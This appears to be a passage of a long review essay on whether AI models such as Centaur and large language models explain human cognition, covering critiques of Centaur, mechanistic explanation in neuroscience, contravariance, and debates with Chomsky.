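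Orr and colleagues are less convincing when they argue that Centaur's generality is an illusion because it only ever predicts the next token. *Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality* (2026) similarly describes every Centaur experiment as one repeated operation, in which the model reads the text so far and adds the next output. By this standard, a person in a psychology laboratory also has only one task, pressing the next key. Describing the task this way doesn't show whether the processing behind each key press or token is the same.

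A more useful suggestion is to give people the same texts that Centaur receives. Many of the original participants saw pictures or had to respond at a certain pace, while Centaur gets a written description. If people behaved differently when they read the description, Centaur would be matching answers from a task it had never done, which would make a shared process less likely.

### Predicting a choice and generating a session

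In most of Binz and colleagues' tests, Centaur predicts only a person's next choice, given everything that person has done so far. Namazova and colleagues argue that a model can do this well even if it can't behave like a person on its own.

Suppose a person plays two slot machines for 100 turns. The left machine pays out more often for the first 50 turns, and the right one does for the last 50. The person plays left for 55 turns, notices the change, and plays right for the other 45. Now suppose a program predicts each choice by giving a 99% probability to whichever machine the person played last. After the first turn, it predicts every choice correctly except the switch, and its average score is about 0.06, which is close to perfect. But if the program plays the game itself, rewards don't affect its choices. It keeps playing the same machine until it switches at random.

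Researchers can detect this problem by making the model *generate* a whole session, feeding each of its own choices back into the text. Namazova and colleagues did so with three tasks:

- **Reversal learning.** This is a game like the one above. Centaur was better than Llama at predicting the next choice. When it played by itself, however, it adapted to the change less than Llama did, and in some sessions it never adapted at all.
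- **The horizon task.** People choose between two slot machines and know whether they have one choice left or six. They explore more when they have six, because they have time to use what they find out. Centaur predicted their choices about as well as a specialised model, but its own sessions did not show this effect.
- **The Wisconsin Card Sorting Test.** People sort cards by a hidden rule, such as colour or shape, which changes without warning. This test was not in Centaur's training data. Centaur made many more errors than people, both by sticking to the old rule and by losing track of the right one.

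The first result is the weakest as a comparison with people, because Namazova and colleagues had Centaur predict the choices of a simple learning program rather than those of human players. Centaur may have been worse at imitating the program than it would have been at imitating people.

The second result appears to contradict Binz and colleagues, who also had Centaur generate sessions of the horizon task. They found that it earned about as many points as people did, 54.1 on average against 52.8, and explored uncertain options to a similar degree. But the two groups measured different things. Binz and colleagues compared total points and overall exploration, while Namazova and colleagues looked at how often Centaur chose the better machine as the number of remaining turns changed. Players can earn the same total in different ways, so the measure Namazova and colleagues used is harder to match.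 It is also closer to what the psychologists who designed the task wanted to find out.

Generating a session rules out more algorithms than predicting the next choice does, including the program that only repeats the last choice.

### Whether Centaur uses the task at all

The success of such a simple program raises the worry that, because people tend to repeat themselves or alternate, Centaur scores well mainly by extending the pattern of earlier choices and ignoring the task. Xie and Zhu (2025) tested this in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*. They found that Centaur could beat specialised models even when the text contained only the choice history, without the task. On other tasks, it did worse than those models once the researchers removed the history.

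In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2026) altered the texts for the four tasks on which Centaur had done best. In one version they deleted the instructions but kept the description of each trial. In another they kept only the choices. In a third they replaced the instructions with an order to always output the letter J, whatever else the text contained.

Given only the choices, Centaur still beat the specialised models on two of the four tasks. In the other two versions, it beat them on all four. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur doesn't really understand instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues.

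The test with the letter J doesn't support this conclusion well. Centaur is meant to predict what a participant will do, and the rest of the text showed a participant who often pressed something other than J. A sensible human reader would also conclude that this person was ignoring the order. Deleting the instructions is not a complete test either, because the description of each trial reveals most of the task. In a game about planting trees, for example, the text still describes each tree and the points the person won or missed. Centaur also did significantly better with the original text than with any altered version, so it was using some of what Liu and Ding removed.

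Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute told Live Science that the study shifts the burden of proof but doesn't refute the broader programme (*Can AI really simulate human thinking?*). Live Science asked Centaur's developers for a response but had not received one when it published the article.

The most thorough test of the shortcut explanation comes from Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*. They trained fourteen smaller models on Psych-101, and used eight of them to measure how much each part of the text contributed to the predictions in 27 experiments. Their measure is the share of learned information that a model retains after they alter the text:

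R = (ln k − NLL with altered text) / (ln k − NLL with full text)

Here k is the number of options, so ln k is the score for guessing. With two options, a model that scores 0.50 on the full text and 0.55 on the altered text retains (0.693 − 0.55) / (0.693 − 0.50), or about 74%. A retention of zero means the model does no better than guessing on the altered text.

| Text available to the model | Retention |
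| --- | --- |
| Full text | 1.00 |
| No instructions | 0.84 |
| Details of stimuli and feedback masked | −0.12 |
| Choice history only | −0.26 |

Oh and Gobet masked the details by replacing phrases such as "a small white triangle" with "a shape", and exact scores with "some points". They also reduced the instructions to a statement of the available choices. The models still received the layout of every trial and every choice the person had made, but they now did worse than guessing.

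These results are strong evidence that the models do more than extend the pattern of earlier choices. The instructions mattered far less than what the participant saw and was told during the trials, which explains why Liu and Ding could delete them with so little effect. Xie and Zhu's finding held for two tasks in which each choice depends on earlier ones, but not on average across the 27 experiments.

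Earlier choices may still help predict later ones, despite the negative numbers. Oh and Gobet's models were trained on complete texts, and a model given an unfamiliar kind of text can be confidently wrong and score worse than guessing. A model trained only on choice histories might have beaten chance. The measurements also come from Oh and Gobet's own models rather than from Centaur, although these models predicted people's choices about as well as a copy of Centaur that Oh and Gobet tested.

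Oh and Gobet then shuffled the order of the earlier trials. This barely changed the predictions in an experiment where people pick the odd one out from three objects and the trials are unrelated. It did change them, as it should, in an experiment where people choose between money now and more money later and each offer depends on the previous answer. These results are suggestive but not conclusive, because there was only one experiment of each kind.

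Even so, Oh and Gobet say that neither their models nor Centaur is a theory of cognition, because such models don't specify how a person arrives at a choice. They propose using the models to estimate noise ceilings. If a theory of some task scores 0.60 and a model like Centaur scores 0.50, the theory has missed something predictable. But the model's score shows only that people are at least that predictable, since a better model might score 0.45.

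Their other results limit where such estimates apply. Model size hardly mattered for the experiments in Psych-101. A model with 0.6 billion weights could match their copy of Centaur if they made the trainable part larger, as Orr and colleagues had guessed it might. But on 18 experiments from outside the training data, only three of the fourteen models beat the best model that had not been trained on human choices. Most of what the smaller models had learned applied only to the kinds of experiment in their training data.

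### A replication with general-purpose models

Da Pelo and colleagues tested whether ordinary language models could match people on the two-step task as well as Centaur does. If so, Centaur's score would be poor evidence of anything special about how it works. The researchers gave five models a document about the task to consult and compared the models' choices with 300 human choices.

| Model | Negative log-likelihood |
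| --- | --- |
| Centaur (published score) | 0.51 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.54 |
| GPT-4o | 0.55 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.56 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.58 |
| Specialised model (published score) | 0.61 |

These scores look close to Centaur's, but the document listed where each spaceship would go and which aliens would give treasure on each trial. People have to discover this by trial and error. When Da Pelo and colleagues removed the reward information for the current trial, the score rose to 0.669 for Llama 4 Maverick and 0.688 for GPT-5.1, which is almost as bad as guessing. The general models had therefore not matched Centaur using only the information that a participant would have.

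The scores were also calculated differently. Centaur's come directly from the probabilities it assigns. Da Pelo and colleagues couldn't obtain these for all the other models, so they asked each model for every choice 150 times and counted the answers. They used a setting called temperature zero, which makes a model give its most probable answer nearly every time. A model that assigned left a probability of 60% and right 40% should then answer "left" almost always, so the count would suggest a probability near 100%. Any variation in the answers came from small inconsistencies in how the models run. Da Pelo and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with Centaur is only approximate.

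They also report that Llama 4 Maverick's score did not differ significantly from Centaur's. That is not evidence that the two scores are equal, particularly because the comparison had to rely on an estimate of how much Centaur's scores varied from choice to choice.

Their brain comparison has a similar problem. They asked three of the models to write down how active 14 brain regions would be at each decision, and compared the answers with people's scans. The average correlations were between 0.86 and 0.93. But the prompt included an example of real activity for each of the game's two stages. Some regions, especially those for vision, are always more active than others in this task, so a model could do well by repeating the examples. The two examples correlate with each other at about 0.89.

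These correlations are not comparable with Centaur's 0.37 either. Da Pelo and colleagues measured whether a model could identify which regions are generally more active, whereas Binz and colleagues measured whether Centaur's activity could predict how each region's activity changes from moment to moment, which is much harder. Da Pelo and colleagues acknowledge that part of the agreement may come from the examples and that their experiment does not replicate the original analysis.

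The replication therefore doesn't provide the example they wanted, an ordinary model that matches people as well as Centaur does under the same conditions, but their logical point doesn't depend on that example.

### The developers' later work

Binz's group has since built Psych-201, a collection about three and a half times the size of Psych-101. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) uses it to test the effect of post-training, the extra training that turns a model that continues text into a helpful assistant. According to Oh and Gobet's summary, post-training made models match human behaviour less well, whatever their family or size and whatever the training was for. Jian-Qiao Zhu, who had co-written the critique of Centaur's shortcuts, is a co-author of the paper.

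The finding resembles those for image recognition and reading times, where more capable networks also became worse models of people. It suggests that psychologists should start from a model that has not yet been trained as an assistant. All five general-purpose models in Da Pelo and colleagues' replication were assistants, which may be one reason they did so badly without the reward information.

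As in Psych-101, nobody in Psych-201 took part in more than one experiment. A theory of the whole mind should be able to explain whether a person who explores a lot in a slot-machine game also takes risks with lotteries. Neither collection can show whether a model gets this right.

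## From a similar computation to an explanation of the human mechanism

Suppose researchers look inside a network that plays the spaceship game and find that it combines the planets' values with the odds of each flight, as a model-based learner does. Suppose they also have good evidence that people do this. The first step, from similar behaviour to similar computation, would then be sound. But the network might not help neuroscientists learn which parts of the brain hold the planets' values, how the brain combines them with the odds, or why people sometimes just repeat whatever last brought a reward.

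### The mapping requirement

Kaplan and Craver (2011), in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, argue that a model explains a phenomenon, rather than redescribing it, only if two conditions plausibly hold. The model's variables must correspond to parts, activities or organisational features of the mechanism, and the dependencies between the variables must correspond to causal relations between those parts. Philosophers call this the model-to-mechanism-mapping requirement, or 3M.

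A model of column addition, for example, might have a variable for the carry, which is 1 if the digits in a column add up to ten or more and 0 otherwise. The next column's digit depends on it. Under 3M, the model explains a person's addition only if something in their brain holds the carry and changing it would change the next digit they write. The mapping can be partial. A model in which only the carry corresponds to something in the brain could explain why people make carrying errors, but not how they remember that 6 and 9 make 15.

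*When mechanistic models explain* (Craver, 2006) had already separated *how-possibly* explanations, which describe a mechanism that could produce a phenomenon, from *how-actually* explanations, which describe the one that does. Its main example is the model of the nerve impulse that Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published in 1952. Their equations predicted how the voltage across a nerve cell's membrane rises and falls as charged particles cross it. In the equations, the flow of potassium depended on a quantity raised to the fourth power, as if four gates all had to be open before potassium could pass. Hodgkin and Huxley warned that the good fit was no evidence for this picture, because quite different equations might have fitted as well. Biologists later found that potassium crosses the membrane through channels built from four similar parts, each of which responds to voltage. This discovery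 did not improve the equations' predictions, but it gave scientists evidence of what the fourth power stood for.

A how-possibly explanation can help researchers decide what to look for. Serre and Pavlick describe experiments in which adding one pattern of activity to a language model makes it answer "good" with "bad", and adding another makes it answer "bueno". The same patterns work for other words. Serre and Pavlick suggest looking for similar regularities in recordings of the human brain. If neuroscientists found them, the evidence about people would come from those recordings, even though the idea of looking for them came from the language model.

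### Treating a network as another brain

Critics have thought it obvious that neural networks fail the mapping requirement, because artificial units don't fire in spikes as neurons do. Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, reply that neuroscientists leave out such details too. A researcher who records only how often each neuron fires assumes that firing rates are enough to explain the behaviour, and so does one who models the behaviour with a network of units that have firing rates.

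Cao and Yamins propose a revised requirement, 3M++, with two conditions. First, the model must be a *runnable abstraction*, meaning it takes the same kind of input as the person or animal, performs the task on new examples and predicts the behaviour. A diagram with one box for each visual area fails this condition because it cannot recognise a cat. Second, the model must map onto an animal's brain in the same way that one animal's brain maps onto another's, which they call *transform similarity*. Even two monkeys don't have neurons that match one to one, so neuroscientists often predict a neuron in one monkey from a weighted sum of the neurons in the same area of another. An encoding model uses the same method to predict a monkey's neurons from a network's units. Cao and Yamins conclude that some networks are reasonably good mechanistic models of the visual system.

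It is fair to ask a network to predict a monkey's brain activity only as well as a second monkey's brain does, but the same score is weaker evidence of a shared mechanism when it comes from the network. Two monkeys have similar genes and grew up in similar ways, so we have good reason to think that their visual areas work alike. Without that background, a network might predict the activity of a neuron that detects the shape of a cat by using a unit that detects fur. Höfling and colleagues found several networks of very different designs that predicted a person's brain activity at least as well as another person's brain did. At any level of detail where those networks differ from one another, at most one can have the brain's mechanism.

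The requirement is even harder to apply to language. Suzuki and Sugawara (2026), in *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics*, conclude that current language models meet neither condition. The models predict too little of how people read, and neuroscientists don't know the brain's stages of language processing well enough to say which model layer should match which brain area. In a 2016 survey by Pascale Tremblay and Anthony Dick, language researchers did not even agree on the locations of the brain's two best-known language areas, Broca's and Wernicke's.

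### Whether hard tasks force similar solutions

Cao and Yamins give a further reason to expect networks and brains to be alike, which they call the *contravariance principle*. The harder a task is, the fewer solutions it has. Many methods would let a network tell two simple shapes apart on a grey background, but far fewer would let it recognise a thousand kinds of object in ordinary photographs. Two systems that both succeed at a hard task are therefore more likely to be similar. If the principle holds, high performance is itself some evidence of a shared mechanism.

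In its simplest form, the principle is true by definition. If one task counts as harder than another when everything that solves it also solves the other, then the harder task cannot have more solutions. But even a few solutions to a hard task can differ greatly. In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by examining up to about 200 million positions a second, far more than any person could. A defender can answer that Deep Blue had resources no brain has, and that the principle applies only to systems with similar designs and resources. This is reasonable, but researchers must then establish those similarities before they can infer anything from success at the task.

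In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) prove versions of the principle for networks that meet such conditions. They call two layers *weakly aligned* if a linear formula converts the activity of one into that of the other, and *strongly aligned* if individual units match one to one, apart from differences in scale. Weak alignment seems much easier to achieve. They show that, for a hard enough task, if two networks are weakly aligned in two successive layers, they must be strongly aligned in the earlier one.

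For example, suppose one layer of network A holds two numbers, x and y, while the same layer of network B holds x + y and x − y. Either pair can be calculated from the other, so the layers are weakly aligned. Each unit then passes on its number if that number is positive and zero otherwise, as units in many networks do.

| Input (x, y) | What A passes on | What B passes on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (1, −1) | (1, 0) | (0, 2) |
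| (1, −3) | (1, 0) | (0, 4) |

Network A now responds identically to two inputs that network B still responds to differently, so no formula could convert A's activity into B's. If later layers use this activity, the two networks can stay aligned only if their individual units already matched.

The theorem also gives a minimum for how many units must match. If a layer has 100 units and no network of that design could do the task with fewer than 80 units in that layer, at least 80% of the units must have a counterpart. A second set of theorems shows that if networks are only just large enough for a hard task and their final layers are weakly aligned, all their earlier layers must be weakly aligned too. Yamins and Nayebi conclude that convergence between artificial networks and brains is "probably inevitable".

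The mathematics applies to networks with similar layers and no spare capacity. Nobody has shown that the brain is such a system, and large language models have a great deal of spare capacity. The principle also suggests that networks should match the brain better as they master harder tasks. For vision, Gokce and colleagues found that the match had nearly stopped improving, and Linsley and colleagues found that it had declined. A defender of the principle might reply that the networks are too large, or that networks with superhuman accuracy are no longer doing the task the brain evolved to do. Either reply may be right, but both imply that success at a hard task does not guarantee a shared mechanism.

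### Explaining without matching parts

Other philosophers reject the mapping requirement itself. Daniel Weiskopf argues in *Models and Mechanisms in Psychological Explanation* (2011) that psychological models can explain abilities such as recognising objects without describing a mechanism. A psychologist might divide reading aloud into identifying the letters, finding the word and retrieving its pronunciation. One brain area might contribute to several of these stages, and one stage might involve many areas. Gualtiero Piccinini and Craver replied that a list of stages is a sketch of a mechanism, and explains more as researchers fill in the parts.

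The disagreement affects how much the second step requires. On Weiskopf's view, researchers who have good evidence that people and a network share an algorithm, and who can describe it, already have a psychological explanation. On Kaplan and Craver's view, they still need to find what carries out the algorithm in the brain. Researchers who have only a network that predicts well don't have an explanation on either view. Weiskopf defends models whose stages a psychologist has written down and can test, and nobody has written down the stages of a model like Centaur.

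Frances Egan goes further than Weiskopf, arguing that researchers can explain an ability by identifying the mathematical function a system computes and showing why computing it in the system's normal surroundings amounts to having the ability. For instance, part of the visual system might calculate where brightness changes most sharply. In everyday scenes such places usually mark the edges of objects, so the calculation helps an animal find them. This is an explanation at Marr's top level, and it doesn't require an algorithm. But the explanation depends on the function, which a researcher has to state. A network that computes the same function would show that the function is computable, which is a much smaller contribution.

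Some explanations work by showing that the parts don't matter. *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience* (Ross, 2014) considers neurons that fire slowly when a current is just strong enough to make them fire, and speed up smoothly as it increases. Neurons with different sets of ion channels behave this way. Mathematicians showed that detailed models of these neurons all reduce to one simple equation near the point where firing begins. The equation explains why such different cells behave alike, although its variable doesn't stand for any particular channel.

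In a related defence of neural networks, the philosopher Catherine Stinson argued in 2020 that their unrealistic neurons are *idealisations*, deliberate simplifications like the frictionless slopes of school physics, and that a network can still share a general type of mechanism with the brain. Idealisation is normal in science, but whether a simplification is harmless depends on what the model is meant to explain. A frictionless slope is a good model of how fast a ball picks up speed, but it can't explain why the ball eventually stops. In Ross's example, mathematicians could prove that the omitted details made no difference. Researchers have no such proof for networks and human thought. A transformer, for example, can look up any earlier word, so it cannot explain why people forget what they have just read.

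Emily Sullivan, another philosopher, thinks critics worry too much about not being able to see inside networks. In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022), she argues that the main obstacle to understanding is *link uncertainty*, a lack of scientific evidence connecting the model to what it is supposed to explain. One of her examples is a network that detects skin cancer from photographs. Doctors already know that a mole's appearance is related to whether it is cancerous, so the network can add to their understanding even if nobody knows how it works. There was no such evidence for a network that was said to detect people's sexual orientation from their faces.

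This correction is useful because even a complete description of a network's algorithm would describe only the network. Researchers would still need evidence that the algorithm has anything to do with people. But Sullivan's medical example also shows why it matters to look inside the network. Kodner, Payne and Heinz (2023) recount in *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* that researchers found some skin-cancer networks were relying on the rulers and surgical ink marks that often appear in photographs of suspicious moles. The link between moles and cancer was well established, but these networks weren't using it, so researchers also need some way to tell whether a network depends on a known link.

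### Models trained on what people produced

Language models raise a difficulty that most scientific models don't. They learn from text that human minds produced, and Centaur learned from human choices as well. When such a model behaves like a person, it may have learned the behaviour from the products of the mechanism that psychologists want to explain.

If language models picked up belief bias from what people write, citing the models to explain the bias would be circular, since the models would have it only because people do. Similarly, a plaster cast of a foot matches the foot closely and would be useful to a shoemaker, but it doesn't explain how feet grow, because the foot caused the cast's shape.

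This applies to abilities as well as mistakes. Griffiths and colleagues point out that neural networks learned to combine familiar ideas in new ways by training on data that symbolic systems generated, such as language and computer code. They conclude that symbols remain useful for describing the problems minds have to solve, even if the brain doesn't manipulate symbols to solve them. The networks' success doesn't explain how people came to produce data with that structure.

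One objection is that children also learn from what other people produce. A child in Glasgow acquires a Glaswegian accent by listening to Glaswegians, and nobody thinks that explanation is circular. Inheriting a pattern from other people can therefore be part of a correct explanation of human behaviour. In that case, the model is a hypothesis about how one generation learns from another, and researchers can test it by giving the model the kind of experience children have. The model would still not explain how the accent first arose. A pattern that children develop without hearing it from adults would need a different explanation.

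Models also inherit patterns from their training data to different degrees. A language model's match with reading times, or the match between Yamins's original network and monkeys' neurons, is harder to attribute to copying, because the training data included neither reading times nor neural recordings. But a network trained on images that people have labelled does inherit their categories, so researchers have to check whether the training data contained the pattern they are trying to explain.

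### Whether language models refute Chomsky

Linguists have argued over the second step more openly than most. Noam Chomsky has long held that children could not learn the grammar of their language from what they hear unless they were born with constraints on the grammars they consider. Linguists call these constraints *universal grammar*, and the argument for them the *poverty of the stimulus*. English speakers turn "The dog that is barking is hungry" into a question by moving the second "is" to the front: "Is the dog that is barking hungry?" A child who has heard only short questions such as "Is the dog hungry?" could just as well conclude that the first "is" should move, and so ask "Is the dog that barking is hungry?" Children very rarely make this mistake.

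In 2023 the psychologist Steven Piantadosi argued that modern language models refute Chomsky's approach. The models learn sophisticated grammar by predicting words, without built-in rules of grammar. Piantadosi describes their design as "relatively unconstrained", expects them to eventually need much less data, and treats the models themselves as theories of language.

In a reply, Kodner and colleagues estimate that children encounter at most about ten million words a year. At that rate, a child would need about 30,000 years to encounter the 300 billion tokens on which OpenAI trained GPT-3. Chomsky's argument concerns learning from little data, so a model's success with an enormous amount does not refute it.

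They also object to inferring a shared mechanism from shared behaviour. They use Guest and Martin's example of the two clocks, and add that knowing how to build a jet should not lead anyone to conclude that birds burn jet fuel. In a public debate with Piantadosi, the philosopher Rosa Cao asked about two students who get the same exam mark, one by understanding the material and the other by cheating.

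The errors that children and networks make suggest that their mechanisms differ. In several languages, young children add a regular ending to an irregular verb, as in "feeled", in roughly 5% to 10% of cases. They give a regular verb an irregular form, such as "wang" as the past tense of "wing", less than 1% of the time. Kodner and colleagues report that networks trained to form past tenses and similar endings have repeatedly failed to reproduce this imbalance.

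Even the models' successes may not require grammar. In a widely used test called BLiMP, a model has to prefer a grammatical sentence to an ungrammatical one. Kodner and colleagues examined its items on subject-verb agreement. In two-thirds of them, the subject was right next to the verb. In the rest, as in "A niece of most senators hasn't descended most slopes", another noun came in between, but the correct noun was always the first. A program that matched the verb to the first noun would have got a perfect score on these items without representing the structure of any sentence.

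These are good reasons not to treat a language model as an account of how children learn. The reply is weaker where Kodner and colleagues argue that a system needs built-in biases to learn efficiently from little data, so a model that managed it would have some form of universal grammar. The need for biases is well supported. But a bias could be as general as a preference for grouping things into nested parts, which might also help with music or planning a journey. If every helpful bias counts as universal grammar, no model could be evidence against it.

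They also doubted that engineers would put much effort into small data. Since then, researchers in the BabyLM Challenge have trained models on no more than 100 million words. According to Suzuki and Sugawara, the best entries did about as well on tests of grammar as models trained on trillions of words. But many of the entries went through their data hundreds or thousands of times, and the tests included BLiMP. Children also use most of this grammar by the age of four, when they have heard perhaps a third of 100 million words.

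### What a model can show without sharing a mechanism

Suzuki and Sugawara think both sides expect the wrong thing of language models. They compare the models with the economist Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of segregated neighbourhoods. Schelling placed two kinds of counter on a grid and moved any counter that had too few neighbours of its own kind, for instance fewer than a third. The grid soon became highly segregated. The model did not resemble any real city and could not show why Chicago, say, was segregated. But it produced segregation on this scale without the strong prejudice that many people had thought necessary.

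Researchers can use a language model to test claims about language in the same way. Suppose a linguist claims that nobody could learn to form English questions without innate knowledge of grammar. If a model with no built-in grammar learns to form them, the claim is false as stated, whatever mechanism the model uses. The table separates claims that researchers can test with a model alone from those that also need evidence about children.

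| Claim | What a successful language model contributes |
| --- | --- |
| Some system can learn this pattern from 100 million words | Shows that it is true |
| No system can learn it without built-in grammar | Shows that it is false, if the model had none built in |
| Children need no innate grammar to learn it | Makes it more plausible, if the model's experience and biases resemble a child's |
| Children learn it by predicting the next word | Shows only that they could, if the same condition holds |

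Piantadosi's argument is strongest against the second claim. It cannot establish the last claim, because finding one way to learn a language doesn't show that children learn it that way.

The evidence on what models learn is mixed. English speakers accept "Who do you think left?" but generally not "Who do you think that left?" Suzuki and Sugawara cite a 2025 study by Imry Ziv and colleagues in which many models did badly on such subtle patterns and often learned patterns found in no human language more easily than real ones. Another 2025 study found that models tuned to follow instructions were generally good at judging several difficult constructions. In 2024 Julie Kallini and colleagues trained small GPT-2 models on English and on scrambled versions of it, and found that they learned real English more efficiently. This counts against Chomsky's claim that language models learn possible and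 impossible languages equally well, though Ziv's results suggest the models' preferences don't closely follow the boundary between the two.

In 2025, Richard Futrell and Kyle Mahowald took a middle position, arguing that language models should change linguistic theory but not replace it. One reason they give is that the models are a "proof of concept" for theories in which grammar is a matter of degree and people learn it from use. Suzuki and Sugawara reply that this phrase leaves the contribution unclear, and suggest reading it as a how-possibly explanation. On that reading, the models show that such theories can produce working grammar, which critics had long said they were too vague to do, but not that people's grammar works the way the models' does.

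Suzuki and Sugawara place how-possibly and how-actually explanations at opposite ends of a continuum, and think that training models on more childlike data moves an explanation towards the how-actually end. Such data does make the possible explanation more relevant to children, but two models trained on it could learn in different ways, and researchers would need further evidence to tell whether children learn like either one.

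### Building a mind and understanding one

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), Iris van Rooij, Olivia Guest and colleagues argue against the wider assumption behind the second step. They call it *makeism*, the view that if thinking is a form of computation, engineers can build a system that thinks as people do, and would come to understand human thought by building it.

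They object that the second part doesn't follow from the first. People can create things they don't understand, even if the physicist Richard Feynman was right when he wrote, "What I cannot create, I do not understand." Bakers made bread for thousands of years before anyone knew that yeast is alive. This is especially true of neural networks, because engineers choose the design and the training data, but training produces the algorithm. Nanda and colleagues built their network before they discovered how it added.

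The paper also contains a mathematical argument that nobody can build such a system in practice by training it on human behaviour. Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer who can sample freely from records of what people do in different situations, and who can use any learning method to find a program that behaves like a person noticeably more often than chance. They argue that this task is *intractable*, meaning that the computing time it needs soon becomes unmanageable as the problem grows. Any AI system built in the near future would therefore be at best a "decoy", and psychologists who took it for a model of the mind would get a distorted picture of people.

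*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024) identifies a flaw in the proof. The informal argument is about human behaviour, but the proof covers records that follow any pattern a computer could generate efficiently. Some of those patterns are extremely hard to learn, and human behaviour may not be one of them. Similarly, a proof that no method can crack every code would not show that nobody can learn Morse code. To repair the argument, van Rooij and colleagues would have to show that human behaviour is one of the hard cases, even though it has a lot of structure that a learner could exploit.

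Because of the flaw, the proof doesn't establish that current systems must be decoys, but the flaw doesn't show that they are good models of the mind either. The objection to makeism doesn't depend on the proof, since it would apply even if engineers had built a system that behaved exactly like a person.

One argument for building systems is that it helps researchers understand them, because they can retrain the same network with one thing changed. Li and Webb varied whether words had fixed roles, and learned what made symbol-like solutions appear. This is a good reason to build networks, but the understanding came from the controlled comparison and was about the networks. Van Rooij and colleagues also want cognitive scientists to keep using AI, as a source of concepts, proofs and simulations for working out what their theories imply. Townsend's comparison of serial and parallel search, for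 example, showed what psychologists could not establish from their timings, and it did not require a machine that remembered digits as people do.

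## What a difference in mechanism does not show

Deep Blue did not choose its moves as Kasparov did, but it could play chess. Evidence that a machine works differently from people counts against the claim that it thinks as they do. It does not show that the machine lacks the ability in question or that it has no mind, since each of those claims needs its own evidence.

| Claim about a system | What supports it | What a different mechanism shows |
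| --- | --- | --- |
| It has an ability, such as adding | Reliable performance across varied conditions | Little, unless the mechanism would fail in some of those conditions |
| It uses a human-like process | Evidence of a shared algorithm | The claim is false at the level of detail where the two differ |
| It has beliefs or is conscious | Philosophers disagree | It depends on the theory of belief or consciousness |

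### Failures with other causes

*Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes two ways of wrongly denying that a language model has an ability. One is *auxiliary oversight*, the assumption that a failed test always means the ability is missing. Psychologists rarely assume this about people, since a student who knows the material can fail an exam because of nerves.

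In 2022 Yair Lakretz and colleagues found that people did better than language models at matching verbs to subjects in sentences with nested clauses. But the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models got only the sentences. When Andrew Lampinen gave models a few examples first, they did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than people had faced.

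The amount of computation can also change a model's answer. One experimental model could refine its internal state many times before answering. Its input described someone who put glow sticks in jars and needed larger jars because something was too big. With the same weights, the model favoured "jars" as the things that were too big after a few rounds of processing, but "glow sticks" after more rounds.

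Researchers could use this defence to excuse any failure, so those who blame an outside cause should show that removing it restores the performance, as Lampinen did. Some kinds of help also change what the test measures. If a model can solve scrambled-alphabet analogies only by running code, the ability belongs to the model and the code together.

The other error, which Millière and Rathkopf call *mechanistic chauvinism*, is to treat any difference from the human strategy as evidence that a model's solution is not general, even when the model does as well as people. In their hypothetical example, a model that had learned a general method for addition would be able to add even if no person used that method, whereas a model that had memorised a list of sums would not, because it would fail on new ones.

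Claude 3.5 Haiku may really add differently from people, since it seems to estimate the size of a sum and find its last digit separately. To find out whether it can add, researchers should test it on many kinds of sums rather than ask whether a child would add that way. Studying the mechanism can still help, because it may reveal where the method fails. The Pizza algorithm with a single circle, for example, fails on numbers directly opposite each other on the circle, and that would be a defect even if people added the same way.

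The same distinction helps with a recent dispute in *Nature*. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue that it does. Marcus objects in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that they confuse high benchmark scores, which developers can often game, with flexibility in the real world. That is a fair objection to a claim about ability, because it concerns the range of conditions in which a system succeeds. But Marcus and two co-authors acknowledge in *Statistical approximation is not general intelligence* that language models have correctly solved some open problems in mathematics. A model can't have copied a solution that nobody had found, so calling its method statistical approximation doesn't make the ability less real.

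AI's abilities may be very uneven. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) predicts that AI will combine superhuman performance in some areas with errors that few people would make. If so, "human-level" describes AI poorly, but odd errors are no reason to deny the abilities it does have.

### "Just" predicting the next word

Some critics argue that, however well a language model performs, it cannot really think because it is "just" a next-token predictor. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, reply that by the same reasoning people are "just next-child producers", since evolution selected our ancestors for leaving descendants. A simple goal can produce a complicated system. They add that developers now train most models further with human feedback and other rewards, so it is often wrong to say that the models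 learned only to predict text.

The analogy shows that a simple goal doesn't imply a simple system, but it doesn't show that predicting text has produced thought. Hussain and colleagues go further and suggest that models may have acquired human-like goals. They support this partly with studies in which training on human text made models more similar to brains, which repeats the fallacy's first step, from similar behaviour to similar computation.

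They object only to critics who treat the word "just" as the whole argument, not to those who identify a specific weakness or argue that a system can't learn what words mean from text alone.

According to *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025), "It's only multiplying matrices" undermines "it's reasoning" if the two explanations compete and the first is better. Often they don't compete. A neuroscientist could describe someone doing a sum as signals passing between neurons, and the person would still be adding. Similarly, predicting what comes after "2 + 2 =" is an arithmetic task. The matrix multiplication explanation is also uninformative, because it fits anything a model might write, so we can't use it to predict which problems the model will get wrong.

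More specific explanations of a model's answer do compete with each other. If a language model answers "ten cents" to the bat-and-ball puzzle because it memorised that answer, it did not work the answer out. If the memorisation explanation is right, the model should stop making the mistake when the puzzle is unfamiliar. Critics of the step from similar behaviour to similar computation usually offer explanations of this kind, so the objection to "just" arguments doesn't apply to theirs.

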